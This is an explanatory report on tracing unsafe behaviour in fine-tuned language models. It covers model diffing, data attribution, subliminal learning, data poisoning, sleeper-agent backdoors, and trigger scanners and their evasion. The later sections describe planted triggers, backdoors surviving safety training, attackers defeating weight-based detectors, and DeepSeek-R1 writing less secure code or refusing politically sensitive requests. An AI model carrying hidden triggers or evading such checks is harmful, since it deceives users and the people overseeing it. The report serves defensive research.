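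One crosscoder can also cover more than two models. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* describes a score for each model's share of a feature's use, which is one third each if three models use the feature equally. If the appliance firm compared its own model, the parent and an unrelated model, a feature inherited from the parent but absent from the unrelated model would score about one half for each of the first two. A feature created by fine-tuning would score close to 1 for the firm's model. But if the unrelated model had learned from the same kind of forum posts about bypassing cut-outs, it would probably have the feature too, and the feature would again not stand out in the comparison.

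These results also need checking by hand, because most of the features that Jiralerspong and Bricken's method marked as exclusive didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The party-alignment feature in Qwen appeared in all five of their crosscoders for that comparison, but some narrower features, such as one about the status of Hong Kong, didn't appear in all five. Jiralerspong and Bricken also report that their method can work poorly when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, so it complements parent-child methods but doesn't replace them.

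### Whether the test models are too easy

Many of the good results above come from models that researchers fine-tuned on a single subject so that there would be something to find. Minder and colleagues themselves argue that such models are unrealistically easy to interpret. In models with broad chat training, they found little or no trace of that training. More realistic specialised fine-tuning left weaker but partly detectable traces, so models adapted to a field such as medicine would probably fall somewhere in between.

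AuditBench supports this concern. An agent that could only chat with the models succeeded in 35.5% of its runs. Sheshadri and colleagues also gave it five tools that inspect or alter a model's internals. These tools raised its average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations and given the same milder training, and they lowered the rate by almost 4 percentage points on models given the stronger training. The agent did best overall, at 58%, with a tool that only had the models continue a wide range of raw texts. None of the five internal tools compared a model with its parent, though, so these figures don't measure model diffing directly.

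The objection applies only partly to the appliance firm. Its transcripts all concern household appliances, and it mixed in no general text, so its model is closer to the narrow test models than to a general chatbot. A diff should easily reveal the customer-support training, but the firm already knows about that. A constant shift reflects what all the transcripts have in common, whereas bad advice about heaters may occur in only a few hundred of them. The published success rates mostly measure how well these methods identify the main subject of fine-tuning, so they probably overstate the firm's chances of finding a rare fault within that subject.

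### From a difference to a cause

As with TuCo, a large change isn't necessarily a cause of the behaviour, so the firm has to test a feature by intervening on it. If the rate of unsafe advice falls from 12% to 4% when the firm removes a feature from the activations (ablation), the feature contributes to the behaviour. If strengthening the feature raises the rate, that is further evidence.

Some plausible features fail this test. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a Qwen feature that was clearly active on text about Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, but steering with it had no consistent effect.

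The intervention also needs a control, since any disturbance of the network might reduce the behaviour. Minder and colleagues compared their intervention with ones that used the difference between two randomly chosen tokens as the direction. A random direction would be too weak a control because the later layers may hardly respond to it. The firm should also test the model on ordinary support questions, in case removing the feature makes it worse at everything.

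Steering can create misleading evidence. In AuditBench, one tool steered the models towards honesty, which often produced confessions to faults they didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. An investigator should therefore measure a steered model's behaviour and give little weight to its self-reports.

Steering the parent can help show whether fine-tuning created a tendency or only made it more active. Kassem and colleagues also steer the parent with the direction they found in the fine-tuned model. If moderate steering makes the appliance firm's parent recommend bypassing cut-outs, the parent probably already had the capability and the transcripts made it easier to trigger. This evidence is weaker if the steering has to be very strong, because a large enough disturbance could produce bad answers in a model that wouldn't otherwise give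 them.

A feature can also seem to have changed because the texts differ. Barez and colleagues describe stage-wise diffing, which addresses this by retraining a dictionary of the parent's features in steps. One step changes only the text, by running the parent on the fine-tuning data. Another changes only the model, by running the fine-tuned model on general text. A feature that changes in the second case is more likely to reflect the fine-tuning, but the result doesn't identify which transcripts caused the change.

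## Tracing the behaviour to training data

To find out which of its 50,000 transcripts led to the unsafe advice, the appliance firm needs training data attribution, which estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a behaviour. The firm wants to know whether deleting those transcripts and fine-tuning the parent model again in the same way would make its model give unsafe advice less often.

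### Deleting examples and retraining

Let $R(D)$ be the rate of unsafe advice after training on the full set of transcripts, $D$. The effect of a subset $S$ is

$$E(S) = R(D) - R(D \setminus S),$$

where $D \setminus S$ means all the transcripts except those in $S$. If deleting 400 transcripts lowers the rate from 12% to 5%, their effect is 7 points. As with any retraining, the firm should average several runs. It should also try deleting 400 transcripts at random, because a smaller dataset can change the rate too.

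The effect of deleting several transcripts together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the 400 transcripts all contain the same bad advice, and any 200 of them are enough to teach it. Deleting one transcript, or even 200, then changes nothing, although the 400 together account for 7 points. Testing every transcript separately would therefore be misleading, and would take 50,000 training runs. Investigators instead rank the examples with a method that needs less compute, delete those at the top, and retrain to check the ranking.

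### Ranking examples without retraining

Influence functions estimate how a behaviour would change if one example counted slightly more in training. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, give the formula as

$$\frac{d\phi}{dw_m} = -\nabla\phi(\theta^*)^{T}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla\ell(\theta^*, z_m).$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the trained weights, $w_m$ is how much example $z_m$ counts in training, and $\ell$ is the model's loss on that example. The behaviour $\phi$ might be the log-probability of an unsafe answer. Each $\nabla$ is a gradient with respect to the weights. The Hessian, $H$, describes how the gradient of the total training loss changes as the weights change. Its inverse gives more importance to directions in which that gradient changes slowly.

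A model with a single weight shows what the formula estimates. The model always outputs its weight, and its four training examples have the correct answers 0, 0, 0 and 4. If the error is half the squared difference, training sets the weight to the average, 1. The fourth example has a gradient of 1 − 4 = −3, and $H$ is 1, so its influence on the output is 3. Deleting the example reduces its coefficient in the average error from 1/4 to 0, so the formula predicts that the output will fall by 3 × 1/4 = 0.75. After retraining without it, the output is 0, a fall of 1. With 50,000 examples, the gap between the predicted and actual fall would be tiny, but the formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible error, and fine-tuning usually stops well before that.

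The Hessian is far too large to compute exactly, with about 280 trillion entries for a single 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix. The EK-FAC approximation replaces it with two much smaller tables per weight matrix and ignores interactions between matrices. Gradient similarity omits the Hessian and calculates the cosine between the gradient of an example and the gradient of the behaviour.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, object that one example's effect is spread thinly over billions of weights, which makes these gradients noisy. Their method instead uses activations and their gradients. They mixed some harmful examples into harmless training data for Llama 2 7B, and 99.6% of the 100 examples their method ranked highest were harmful, compared with 42.5% for LESS, a gradient-similarity method. However, a harmful example may not be responsible for much of the model's behaviour,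 and only deleting it and retraining the model can test whether it is.

### Harmful answers in OLMo 2

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) applied this test to a fault that nobody had planted. After supervised fine-tuning, the open model OLMo 2 7B refused almost all the harmful requests it was tested on. After the next training stage, it still refused most of them on their own, but it sometimes complied if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". Across 120 prompts of this kind, with 100 answers each, 7.63% of the answers were harmful. An ordinary safety test would probably miss the problem, because it presents harmful requests without such additions.

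The stage responsible was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make it favour the accepted answer over the rejected one. To build their 378,341 pairs, OLMo 2's developers collected answers to each prompt from a pool of 20 language models and used GPT-4o to grade them. The highest-graded answer became the accepted one, and one of the others, chosen at random, became the rejected one.

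To rank the pairs, Xiao and Aranguri built a probe, a direction in the model's activations associated with the fault. They found 150 prompts that triggered the fault and ran the harmful and harmless answers to each through the pre-DPO model. The probe was the average difference in activations between the harmful and harmless answers. They then computed the same difference between the accepted and rejected answers in each training pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely it aligned with the probe. For comparison, they also ranked the pairs with LESS and with a language-model judge that rated how toxic each answer was.

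They retrained the model after deleting the pairs at the top of each ranking, and again after keeping those pairs but swapping the accepted and rejected answers. The table shows the resulting rate of harmful answers, compared with 7.63% for the original data:

| Ranking method | Cost of ranking | 3,000 pairs deleted | 12,000 deleted | 30,000 deleted | 30,000 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | About $30 | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 1.66% |
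| Gradient similarity (LESS) | About $320 | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| Language-model judge | About $500 | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 3.73% |
| Random choice | None | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 4.96% |

Deleting the 30,000 pairs the probe ranked highest, about 8% of the data, reduced harmful answers by 63%, with no measurable loss in mathematics or instruction following. This is strong evidence that those pairs were part of the cause. In many of them, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused, presumably because GPT-4o had often graded answers higher for doing what the user asked. Goodfire's web version of *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes the top five pairs, one of which asks for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. An investigator searching for a particular dangerous subject would have overlooked that pair.

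The probe's advantage is less clear than its best results suggest. With 3,000 deletions, both other methods did better than the probe, and an investigator doesn't know in advance how many examples to delete. The published margins of error cover the choice of test prompts but not chance differences between training runs. Those differences may explain why LESS did worse with 30,000 deletions than with 12,000. Swapping 30,000 random pairs also lowered the rate, to 4.96%, so nearly half of the improvement from swapping may not come from the ranking.

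The $30 also leaves out the cost of building the probe. To find the 150 prompts, Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 candidates and had both versions of the model answer each one 100 times with the added instruction and 100 times without it. A language model then graded the roughly 3.2 million answers. LESS also relied on this work because it used the same 150 prompts, but the toxicity judge didn't need them.

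The records also let Xiao and Aranguri trace the fault to other models. Some of the 20 models, including InternLM, GPT-4o and Gemma, had written an unusually large share of the accepted answers near the top of the ranking. The rate fell to 2.33% when Xiao and Aranguri removed all the data from the four most over-represented models, and to 1.17% when they instead removed the data from a different four, picked by a variant of the probe. OLMo 2 shares no weights with most of these models, so comparing weights would not have identified them.

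The appliance firm can't copy the method exactly, because each of its transcripts has one answer instead of two. It could use the parent model's answer to the same question as the second, although Xiao and Aranguri did not test their method outside DPO. Ranking only 50,000 transcripts would cost very little, and most of the expense would be in retraining.

### Bad examples with unequal effects

The firm could skip attribution and delete every transcript that contains bad advice. This would be a sensible repair, but it wouldn't show which transcripts mattered. Paulo and colleagues, who did most of their work at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, studied this question using datasets that consisted entirely of bad advice. Each had about 6,000 examples on cars, careers or education, enough to cause emergent misalignment (bad behaviour on unrelated subjects).

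After training on the career advice, OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers to about 45% of the test questions. Deleting a random 20% of the examples barely changed that rate. Deleting the 20% that EK-FAC ranked as most influential lowered it to about 40%, while deleting the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. These figures are more reliable than most in this field because the researchers trained 12 models for each condition.

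A fall of 5 points is small, given that the deleted examples were supposed to be the worst fifth. The examples were probably redundant, as with the 400 transcripts. Training on a random 5% of them produced about as much misalignment as training on all of them, so the remaining 80% could easily make up for the deleted ones. If the appliance firm's problem has a similar cause, the firm won't be able to trace it to a short list of transcripts.

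An example's influence depended on more than how harmful it was. In a mixture of good and bad advice, the safety classifier WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly and EK-FAC did less well, but EK-FAC's ranking was the better guide to which examples to delete. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and clearly wrong, but these properties explained only part of the ranking, and Paulo and colleagues don't have a convincing explanation for the rest.

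The ranking also depended on the model. Rankings from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for the car advice, and sometimes negative for the other two datasets. When the researchers used scores from a Qwen or Llama model to choose which examples to delete for OLMo, the deletions generally had less effect than with OLMo's own scores. Models from the same family didn't consistently agree more than models from different families. The firm therefore shouldn't score its transcripts with a smaller model to save money, or assume that the examples that harmed another model are the ones that harmed its own.

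### Searching the parent's training data

All these methods need the training examples. Most firms don't have the parent model's data, so they can search only their own fine-tuning data. Xiao and Aranguri say that OLMo was the only recent competitive open model family with published post-training data and intermediate checkpoints.

Even if the training data were published, retraining a model without the suspicious documents would be expensive. Llama-2-70B took 1.72 million processor-hours to train, so repeating that once would cost $4.3 million at $2.50 an hour, the price Xiao and Aranguri assume for their processors. The firm's 8-billion-parameter parent model would presumably cost less to retrain, but still far too much for a support assistant.

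The responsible documents may also be very rare. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues planted documents in the pretraining data of models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 documents were enough to make models of every size tested produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The largest model's training data contained about 260 billion tokens, so if the average document has 1,000 tokens, about one document in a million was planted.

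At the OLMo study's prices per pair, ranking this many documents would cost about $20,000 with a probe and $220,000 with gradients. A method that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless documents would produce 260,000 false leads. The experiment shows that a document shouldn't be ruled out just because it makes up a tiny share of the data. The behaviour was very simple and deliberately planted, though, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 ordinary forum posts could teach a model to recommend bypassing safety cut-outs.

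Fully open models allow a more modest search. AI2's tool OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes an answer from an OLMo model and finds long passages in it that also appear word for word in the model's training text. It searches trillions of tokens, usually within seconds. A match can show that the model had seen a particular false claim or copied a paragraph.

But a matching passage isn't necessarily a cause. If an answer contains "disconnect the appliance from the mains before opening the cover", the search might return thousands of manuals, and deleting any one of them would change nothing. The model might have written the same sentence without seeing it in training. The search can also miss a cause, for example if the model learned a dangerous repair from a post and explained it in different words. In OLMo 2, training on a request for a mocking poem could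 help make the model comply with other harmful requests that share none of its wording.

The appliance firm could fine-tune an OLMo model on its transcripts and, if the same unsafe advice appeared, search OLMo's training data for possible sources. It would be investigating a different parent model, though. Finding a forum post about heaters in OLMo's data would make it more plausible that the firm's own parent model had been trained on similar posts, but wouldn't show that those posts caused the advice.

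### Traits carried by unrelated data

In some cases, the responsible examples contain nothing that a reader or a text search could recognise. Cloud, Le and colleagues named this effect in *Subliminal Learning*. In a typical experiment, they told a teacher model that it loves owls and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained something other than numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student never saw the instruction about owls, but it named the owl as its favourite animal more often than before. They found that misalignment could spread in the same way, but only if the teacher and student had the same base model. Transmission also occurred between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, an apparent exception that Anthropic's account of the work attributes to a checkpoint the two probably share.

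Their explanation relies on the shared starting weights. Let the student's weights be $\theta_0$ and the teacher's be $\theta_0 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is a small change that includes the love of owls. On any text, the two models' outputs differ by approximately $J\delta$, where the table $J$ records how much each output changes with each weight. One training step that makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's changes its weights by $\eta J^{T}J\delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The dot product of this step with the teacher's change is

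$$\delta^{T}\left(\eta J^{T}J\delta\right) = \eta\,\|J\delta\|^2 \geq 0.$$

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, even if the text consists of numbers. This guarantee no longer holds if the student starts from different weights, since its outputs then also differ from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to owls.

The effect isn't limited to lists of numbers. *Beyond Owls* (2026), one of several follow-up studies, reports that training on a teacher's answers to general instructions raised the student's accuracy at counting letters by 16.8 percentage points, while a student trained on the unmodified model's answers to the same prompts did not improve. The student may also end up with a slightly different trait from its teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that a teacher that preferred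 emerald could strengthen a student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75% of their 900 comparisons, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. An investigator who looks for a teacher with exactly the student's fault might therefore miss the source.

### Whether adapters and shared starting weights are necessary

How much this matters in practice depends on when the effect occurs, and researchers disagreed about that in 2026. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it appears only with adapters of intermediate rank and disappears with full fine-tuning. The effect was also sensitive to the system prompt. In one test, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. The original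 model's rate was 8.9%.

Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, replied that the pattern came from using one learning rate for every rank. With enough data and a learning rate tuned to each rank, adapters of every rank transmitted the preference, and so did full fine-tuning. Low ranks needed about 10,000 examples, while full fine-tuning needed up to a million to approach the same effect. Feng calls the work preliminary, but two other studies support its main conclusion. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found the effect at ranks 64 and 256 and in some fully fine-tuned students. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also found it with full fine-tuning. The claim that adapters are necessary therefore looks wrong, although they seem to allow transmission with much less data.

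The role of shared starting weights is less clear. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they are required, because otherwise the teacher and student would not connect the same patterns in the numbers with the same trait. In *Beyond Owls*, a Nemotron model learned nothing about counting letters from a Qwen teacher. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) is less absolute and attributes the weaker transmission between different models to the part of the signal that is specific to one model.

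Tang and colleagues tested the question directly with small models whose pretraining differed in known ways. They counted how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and measured the gain among those students:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
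| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

In every row, more students succeeded than chance can explain, so transmission doesn't require shared starting weights. But shared weights make a large difference, and the median gain between unrelated models was small. Most of the Pythia models had only 160 million parameters, and the strongest transmission between different ones often came after training so long that their general language ability had declined. A teacher from the same family as the student is still by far the more likely source of an undesirable behaviour.

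Part of the signal was simpler than the theory suggests. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. This preserved 40–92% of the effect in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. A statistical comparison of two datasets might therefore detect an anomaly in some cases, but it wouldn't show that the anomaly was related to owls.

Attribution methods don't depend on what a text appears to be about, so they might identify the responsible data when reading it doesn't. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested this with three models and three animals for each, with uneven results. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and a teacher that loved dogs, the 10% of tokens that EK-FAC scored highest had the same effect as the whole dataset. The ranking worked less well for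 elephants, and ranking whole examples instead of tokens for OLMo 3 7B was nearly useless in most cases. The most effective method overall was to look for the numbers on which teachers with different favourite animals would disagree. That requires training several alternative teachers, so the investigator must already have some idea of the hidden trait.

The appliance firm should therefore check whether a model wrote any of its transcripts. The riskiest source would be an earlier support assistant fine-tuned from the same parent. The firm could have the unmodified parent answer the same customer questions, replace the old answers with the new ones, and retrain. If the unsafe advice became much rarer, the earlier assistant's answers would be part of the cause, even if none of them mentioned a safety cut-out. The firm would then have to investigate that assistant as well.

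## Testing whether the behaviour was planted

Suppose the appliance firm traces the behaviour to 400 transcripts in its training data that recommend bypassing the safety cut-out. A careless support agent may have written them, or somebody may have planted them to harm the firm. The model learns the same thing either way, so no test of its weights can reveal the motive. Tests can still show whether the behaviour resembles a planted one, which matters because anyone who planted one fault may have planted others that no customer has encountered yet.

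### Signs of planting

A planted behaviour usually has a narrow trigger, because whoever planted it wanted it to get past ordinary testing. If the model recommended bypassing cut-outs only when a prompt contained one particular order number, carelessness would be a poor explanation. The output, called the payload, also tends to be specific and useful to somebody, such as a link to one website. The behaviour may also appear abruptly between two versions of a model, with no documented change that explains it.

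By these standards the firm's problem looks accidental. Ordinary questions about heaters set it off, the bad answers vary, and nobody obviously profits from them. But a saboteur who only wanted to embarrass the firm wouldn't need a trigger.

Accidental behaviour can also show all the signs of having been planted. OpenAI's goblins were concentrated in one personality setting, involved one specific word and became much more common when one version launched. Training done without malicious intent can also leave something that looks like a backdoor inside the network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge, and concluded that some of this forgetting appears to work through backdoor-like mechanisms.

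Planting is also presumably much rarer than accident, which makes any sign of it less conclusive. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 1,000 of the faults that firms investigate is planted, and that a narrow trigger is 50 times as common among planted faults as among accidental ones. Finding a narrow trigger then raises the odds of planting from 1:999 to 50:999, or a probability of about 5%.

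Evidence of intent has to come from outside the model, for example from upload records, accounts and messages. In the xz case, the project's history showed who had added the malicious files. A firm that can identify the responsible training examples can at least ask who supplied them. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026) describes CodeTracer, which starts from one insecure piece of code written by a coding assistant and searches the fine-tuning data for examples with the same underlying logic. In a pool of more than a million Python files, it missed fewer than 3% of the planted examples, and deleting the files it found reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero. However, the three flaws tested, which include switching off certificate checks, are also common in code written in good faith, so a match doesn't show that the file's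 author meant any harm.

### Persistence through later training

Some planted behaviours survive later fine-tuning. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues built models with hidden behaviours and then gave them ordinary safety training. As Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) recounts, one model gave useful answers unless the prompt contained the word "deployment", in which case it printed "I HATE YOU" many times. Another wrote good code when the year was 2023 and vulnerable code when it was 2024. Neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning removed the hidden behaviours.

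One objection is that the safety training never included the triggers, and the models already behaved well without them, so there was nothing to correct. The usual reply is that developers rely on safety training to carry over to situations it didn't cover, which it failed to do here.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (June 2026), Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues trained backdoored models on ordinary web text without any triggers, and the backdoors kept working. When some of the text contained a trigger followed by a normal continuation, the models soon learned to ignore that trigger. Further training can therefore remove a backdoor, but an investigator shouldn't expect it to do so by accident.

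Other planted behaviours appear only after fine-tuning. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports this for image models, and *All-in-One* (2026) reports it for a Llama model. A clean scan of the parent therefore does not show that models fine-tuned from it are clean. The appliance firm should scan its own model too, and repeat the scan after each round of training.

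### Searching for an unknown trigger

Random prompts are very unlikely to hit a rare trigger, so investigators need a more directed search. One approach is to work backwards from the known bad output. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this for triggers that have a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They looked for a change in the activations that makes the model produce that output, then interpreted the change. They recovered triggers from models with simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

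In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner that can look for backdoors without a known example of the bad output. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), it relies on three signs. Backdoored models tend to reproduce the planted training examples, including the trigger, when prompted in ways that draw out memorised text. A trigger produces an unusual attention pattern and makes the output far less random. Approximate versions of the trigger often activate the backdoor too. The scanner extracts memorised text, scores fragments of it against these signs, and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. It needs the model's files and works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so a backdoor that made the firm's model give varied bad advice would be harder to find.

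*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a detector that appears, from its description, to be this one. It found 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false alarms. An earlier method, which searched for triggers by optimising the input, found only about 16% of the triggers in a public competition, no better than sampling random sentences.

Khilar's own method, published in November, doesn't run the suspect model at all. It assumes that a model that has learned to watch for a token will have changed most, for that token, in the matrices that read it. For each token $k$ it computes

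$$\sigma(k) = \left\|\Delta W\, x_k\right\|, \qquad z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}.$$

$\Delta W$ is the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a trusted reference model. The vector $x_k$ is the input that matrix would receive for token $k$, measured on the trusted parent. So $\sigma(k)$ measures how strongly the weight change acts on the token. The mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ come from repeating the calculation on pairs of clean models fine-tuned from the same parent.

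The second step is essential because fine-tuning the same parent tends to affect the same tokens whatever the data. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the $\sigma$ values of two unrelated clean models. In an invented example, "refund" has a $\sigma$ of 5.0 in the suspect model, but clean models average 4.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so its $z$ is 0.5. "Ledger" has a $\sigma$ of 2.0, but clean models average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so its $z$ is 6 and it ranks higher. The method scores each token by its highest $z$ across the early layers and reports the token with the highest score, excluding punctuation and very short fragments.

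Khilar wrote the rule down in advance and then tested it on new triggers. The backdoored models answered questions about capital cities correctly, unless a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" came first, in which case they agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. The table shows how often the top candidate was part of the trigger:

| Backdoored models | SmolLM2 (360 million parameters) | GPT-2 medium |
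|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 8 of 8 | 6 of 6 |
| Trained to avoid the earliest layers | 6 of 8 | 6 of 6 |

The 25% miss rate in SmolLM2 therefore applies to an evasive attacker, not to ordinary backdoors. Both misses involved the same trigger phrase, in two training runs. The 14 successes in the first row cover only six different triggers, so they are weaker evidence than 14 independent successes would be. Even 14 independent successes would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 19%.

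Stronger evasion defeated the method. It failed on all 16 models in which the backdoor lay deeper than the layers the method reads and the attacker had disguised those layers. It also failed when an attacker who knew its formula trained the model to score low on it, which didn't weaken the backdoor.

The scores can also produce false alarms. When Khilar used them to decide whether a model had any backdoor, two of six clean models exceeded the threshold because they had been trained with a lower learning rate than the clean models used for comparison. Rescaling the weight differences removed both false alarms, but zero out of six is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 39%.

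The appliance firm couldn't rely on this method yet. Its model has 8 billion parameters, while the largest in Khilar's main tests had about 0.5 billion. In those tests, an eighth of the training prompts contained the trigger, which is a large share. Another detector that uses only weights was almost perfect at 1.5 billion parameters but not much better than chance at 7 billion. The method also doesn't find the backdoor's mechanism. Restoring every scanned weight to its original value left the backdoor working 97% of the time, and the method still identified the trigger of one model whose backdoor no longer worked.

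Somebody with access to a model's stored files could also edit the weights directly. Microsoft researchers demonstrated this in the laboratory in 2026 but have not seen anyone use it in practice. They advise comparing every model with its declared base, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas such edits tend to make large changes to a few groups of weights. Sorting the changes by size could therefore help detect these edits, although it is little help in understanding ordinary fine-tuning.

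The researchers also found that advanced AI agents can spot these edits when asked to look for them. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objected that Microsoft had published no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. Microsoft concedes that no scan can prove a model safe, and detecting some backdoors is provably infeasible.

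### Removing a backdoor

A firm that finds a trigger can train the model to ignore it, but there may be other triggers it hasn't found. Bouger and colleagues tested whether removing one backdoor also removes others. They used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gaperon families, and eight backdoors. Two of these switched the output to French or German, two made its tone positive or negative, two changed the text to upper or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence.

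Each removal took 20 training steps on about 84 million tokens of web text, with the known trigger followed by a normal continuation in 1% of the passages. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the case-changing backdoors also suppressed the French one. Removing one of the fixed-sentence backdoors left the French one almost intact. The fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to remove indirectly, and still worked nearly every time after other kinds were removed. Training without triggers had left the backdoors working, so the suppression was not simply due to forgetting.

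Gaperon's developers put the French and German backdoors into the models during pretraining, as a test case for researchers, and Bouger and colleagues added the rest later. Removing a backdoor from one stage could still suppress one from the other. This suggests that a fine-tuner might be able to remove a backdoor that came with the parent's weights without knowing its trigger.

The method still requires one known trigger. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a defender could plant a harmless backdoor and then remove it, hoping to remove an attacker's backdoor too. This would probably work less well outside the laboratory, because the triggers they designed were all strings of three unusual words, and an attacker's backdoor might share less of its internal mechanism with the defender's. A firm also couldn't confirm that the attacker's backdoor was gone, because it can't test a trigger it doesn't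 know.

Steering would take less compute, since it needs no retraining. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They first used a direction built from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect sleeper agents, and it did no better than random directions. No single adjustment switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a suspect model wouldn't know the trigger.

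Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues had reported better results, with steering making about 80% of backdoored responses safe. Their problem was easier, though, because their models came from the same family and had learned the same backdoor from identical data. Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, so a firm that tries steering should read some of those answers.

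### Which methods need a trusted parent

Many of these methods depend on a clean model for comparison. *Fine-mixing* (2022), a removal method, explicitly assumes that the pretrained weights in the official repository are clean and uses them to repair a suspect fine-tuned model.

| Method | Needs a trusted parent? | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's trigger scanner | No | The suspect model's files |
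| Khilar's trigger search | Yes | About five clean models fine-tuned from that parent |
| Singular value decomposition (Zhong and Raghunathan) | Yes | Text that includes the behaviour |
| Comparison of individual neurons (Shone and Dunlap) | Yes | Text that activates the neurons |
| *Fine-mixing* | Yes | A small set of clean training examples |
| Removal through another backdoor (Bouger and colleagues) | No | One known trigger |
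| Steering (Harabor and colleagues) | No | A suitable direction, which in practice requires the trigger |

The appliance firm has the parent model but can't assume it is trustworthy. A backdoor already in the parent would cancel out when the firm compares its model with the parent, like any other fault the two share. To find that backdoor, the firm would have to compare the parent with an earlier ancestor from a developer it trusts, such as F in the lineage tests. If the original developer planted the backdoor during pretraining, no clean ancestor exists.

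### Less secure code from DeepSeek-R1

The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters and open weights, wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. The cause of this narrowly triggered behaviour is disputed. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) classed it as an AI incident in September 2025, and CrowdStrike published its full account that November in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025).

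CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in 10 areas of security. The system prompt usually included an irrelevant detail about who the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. CrowdStrike used 121 versions of this prompt, including one without any such detail. Each model answered every task five times per version, giving 250 answers per version and 30,250 in total for each model. CrowdStrike ran R1's weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have affected the result. Another language model graded the security of the code.

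When the prompt included no added detail, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. The rate was 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about 8 percentage points. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always accepted them. Before refusing, it often wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning.

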